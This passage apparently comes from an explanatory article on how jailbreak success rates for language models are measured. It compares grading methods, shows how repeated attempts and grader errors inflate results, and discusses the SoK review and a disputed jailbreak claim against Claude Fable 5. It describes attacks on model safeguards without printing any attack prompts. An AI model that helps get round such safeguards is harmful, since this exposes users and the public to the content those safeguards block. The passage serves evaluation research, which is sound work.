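|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 96.0% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Language model with criteria | 2.7% | 37.3% | 26.8% |

Attack A is the best of the eight according to the first two graders and the worst according to the third. The researchers read 50 of the final responses it got from one model, and 31 only restated the request, with no refusal and no harmful information. The third grader isn't always the strictest, since the classifier gave Attack B no successes.

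The number of attempts can matter as much as the grader. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna. One led by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed by 50 points after they limited both attacks to five responses per request. They had also changed how that attack searched, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

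Extra attempts also give a grader more chances to make mistakes. If a grader wrongly passes 2.3% of failed responses, FAR.AI's overall figure, and its errors are independent, it has about a 90% chance of passing at least one of 100 refusals of the same request.

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 studies, argues that a success rate describes a whole test configuration: the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests and the grader. In the paper's own experiments, with 11 models and 20 attacks, some models had low success rates because they couldn't carry out the altered requests, not because they refused them. Similarly, the image classifier that outputs "dog" for every picture has a perfect fooling ratio of zero. A more capable successor to one of these language models might understand the same requests and answer them. Hong and colleagues also found that giving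 the grader a different description of the forbidden behaviour could change the success rate for identical responses.

A response that clearly complies may still be wrong or useless. FAR.AI's grader checks whether an answer is specific and relevant, but not whether it is accurate. The UK AI Security Institute uses a stricter standard, and the universal jailbreaks it reports produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

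Public disputes about jailbreaks also depend on how success is defined. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that a researcher shared examples of a supposed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already publicly available. A test that counts any response without a refusal could still record those outputs as successes. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.
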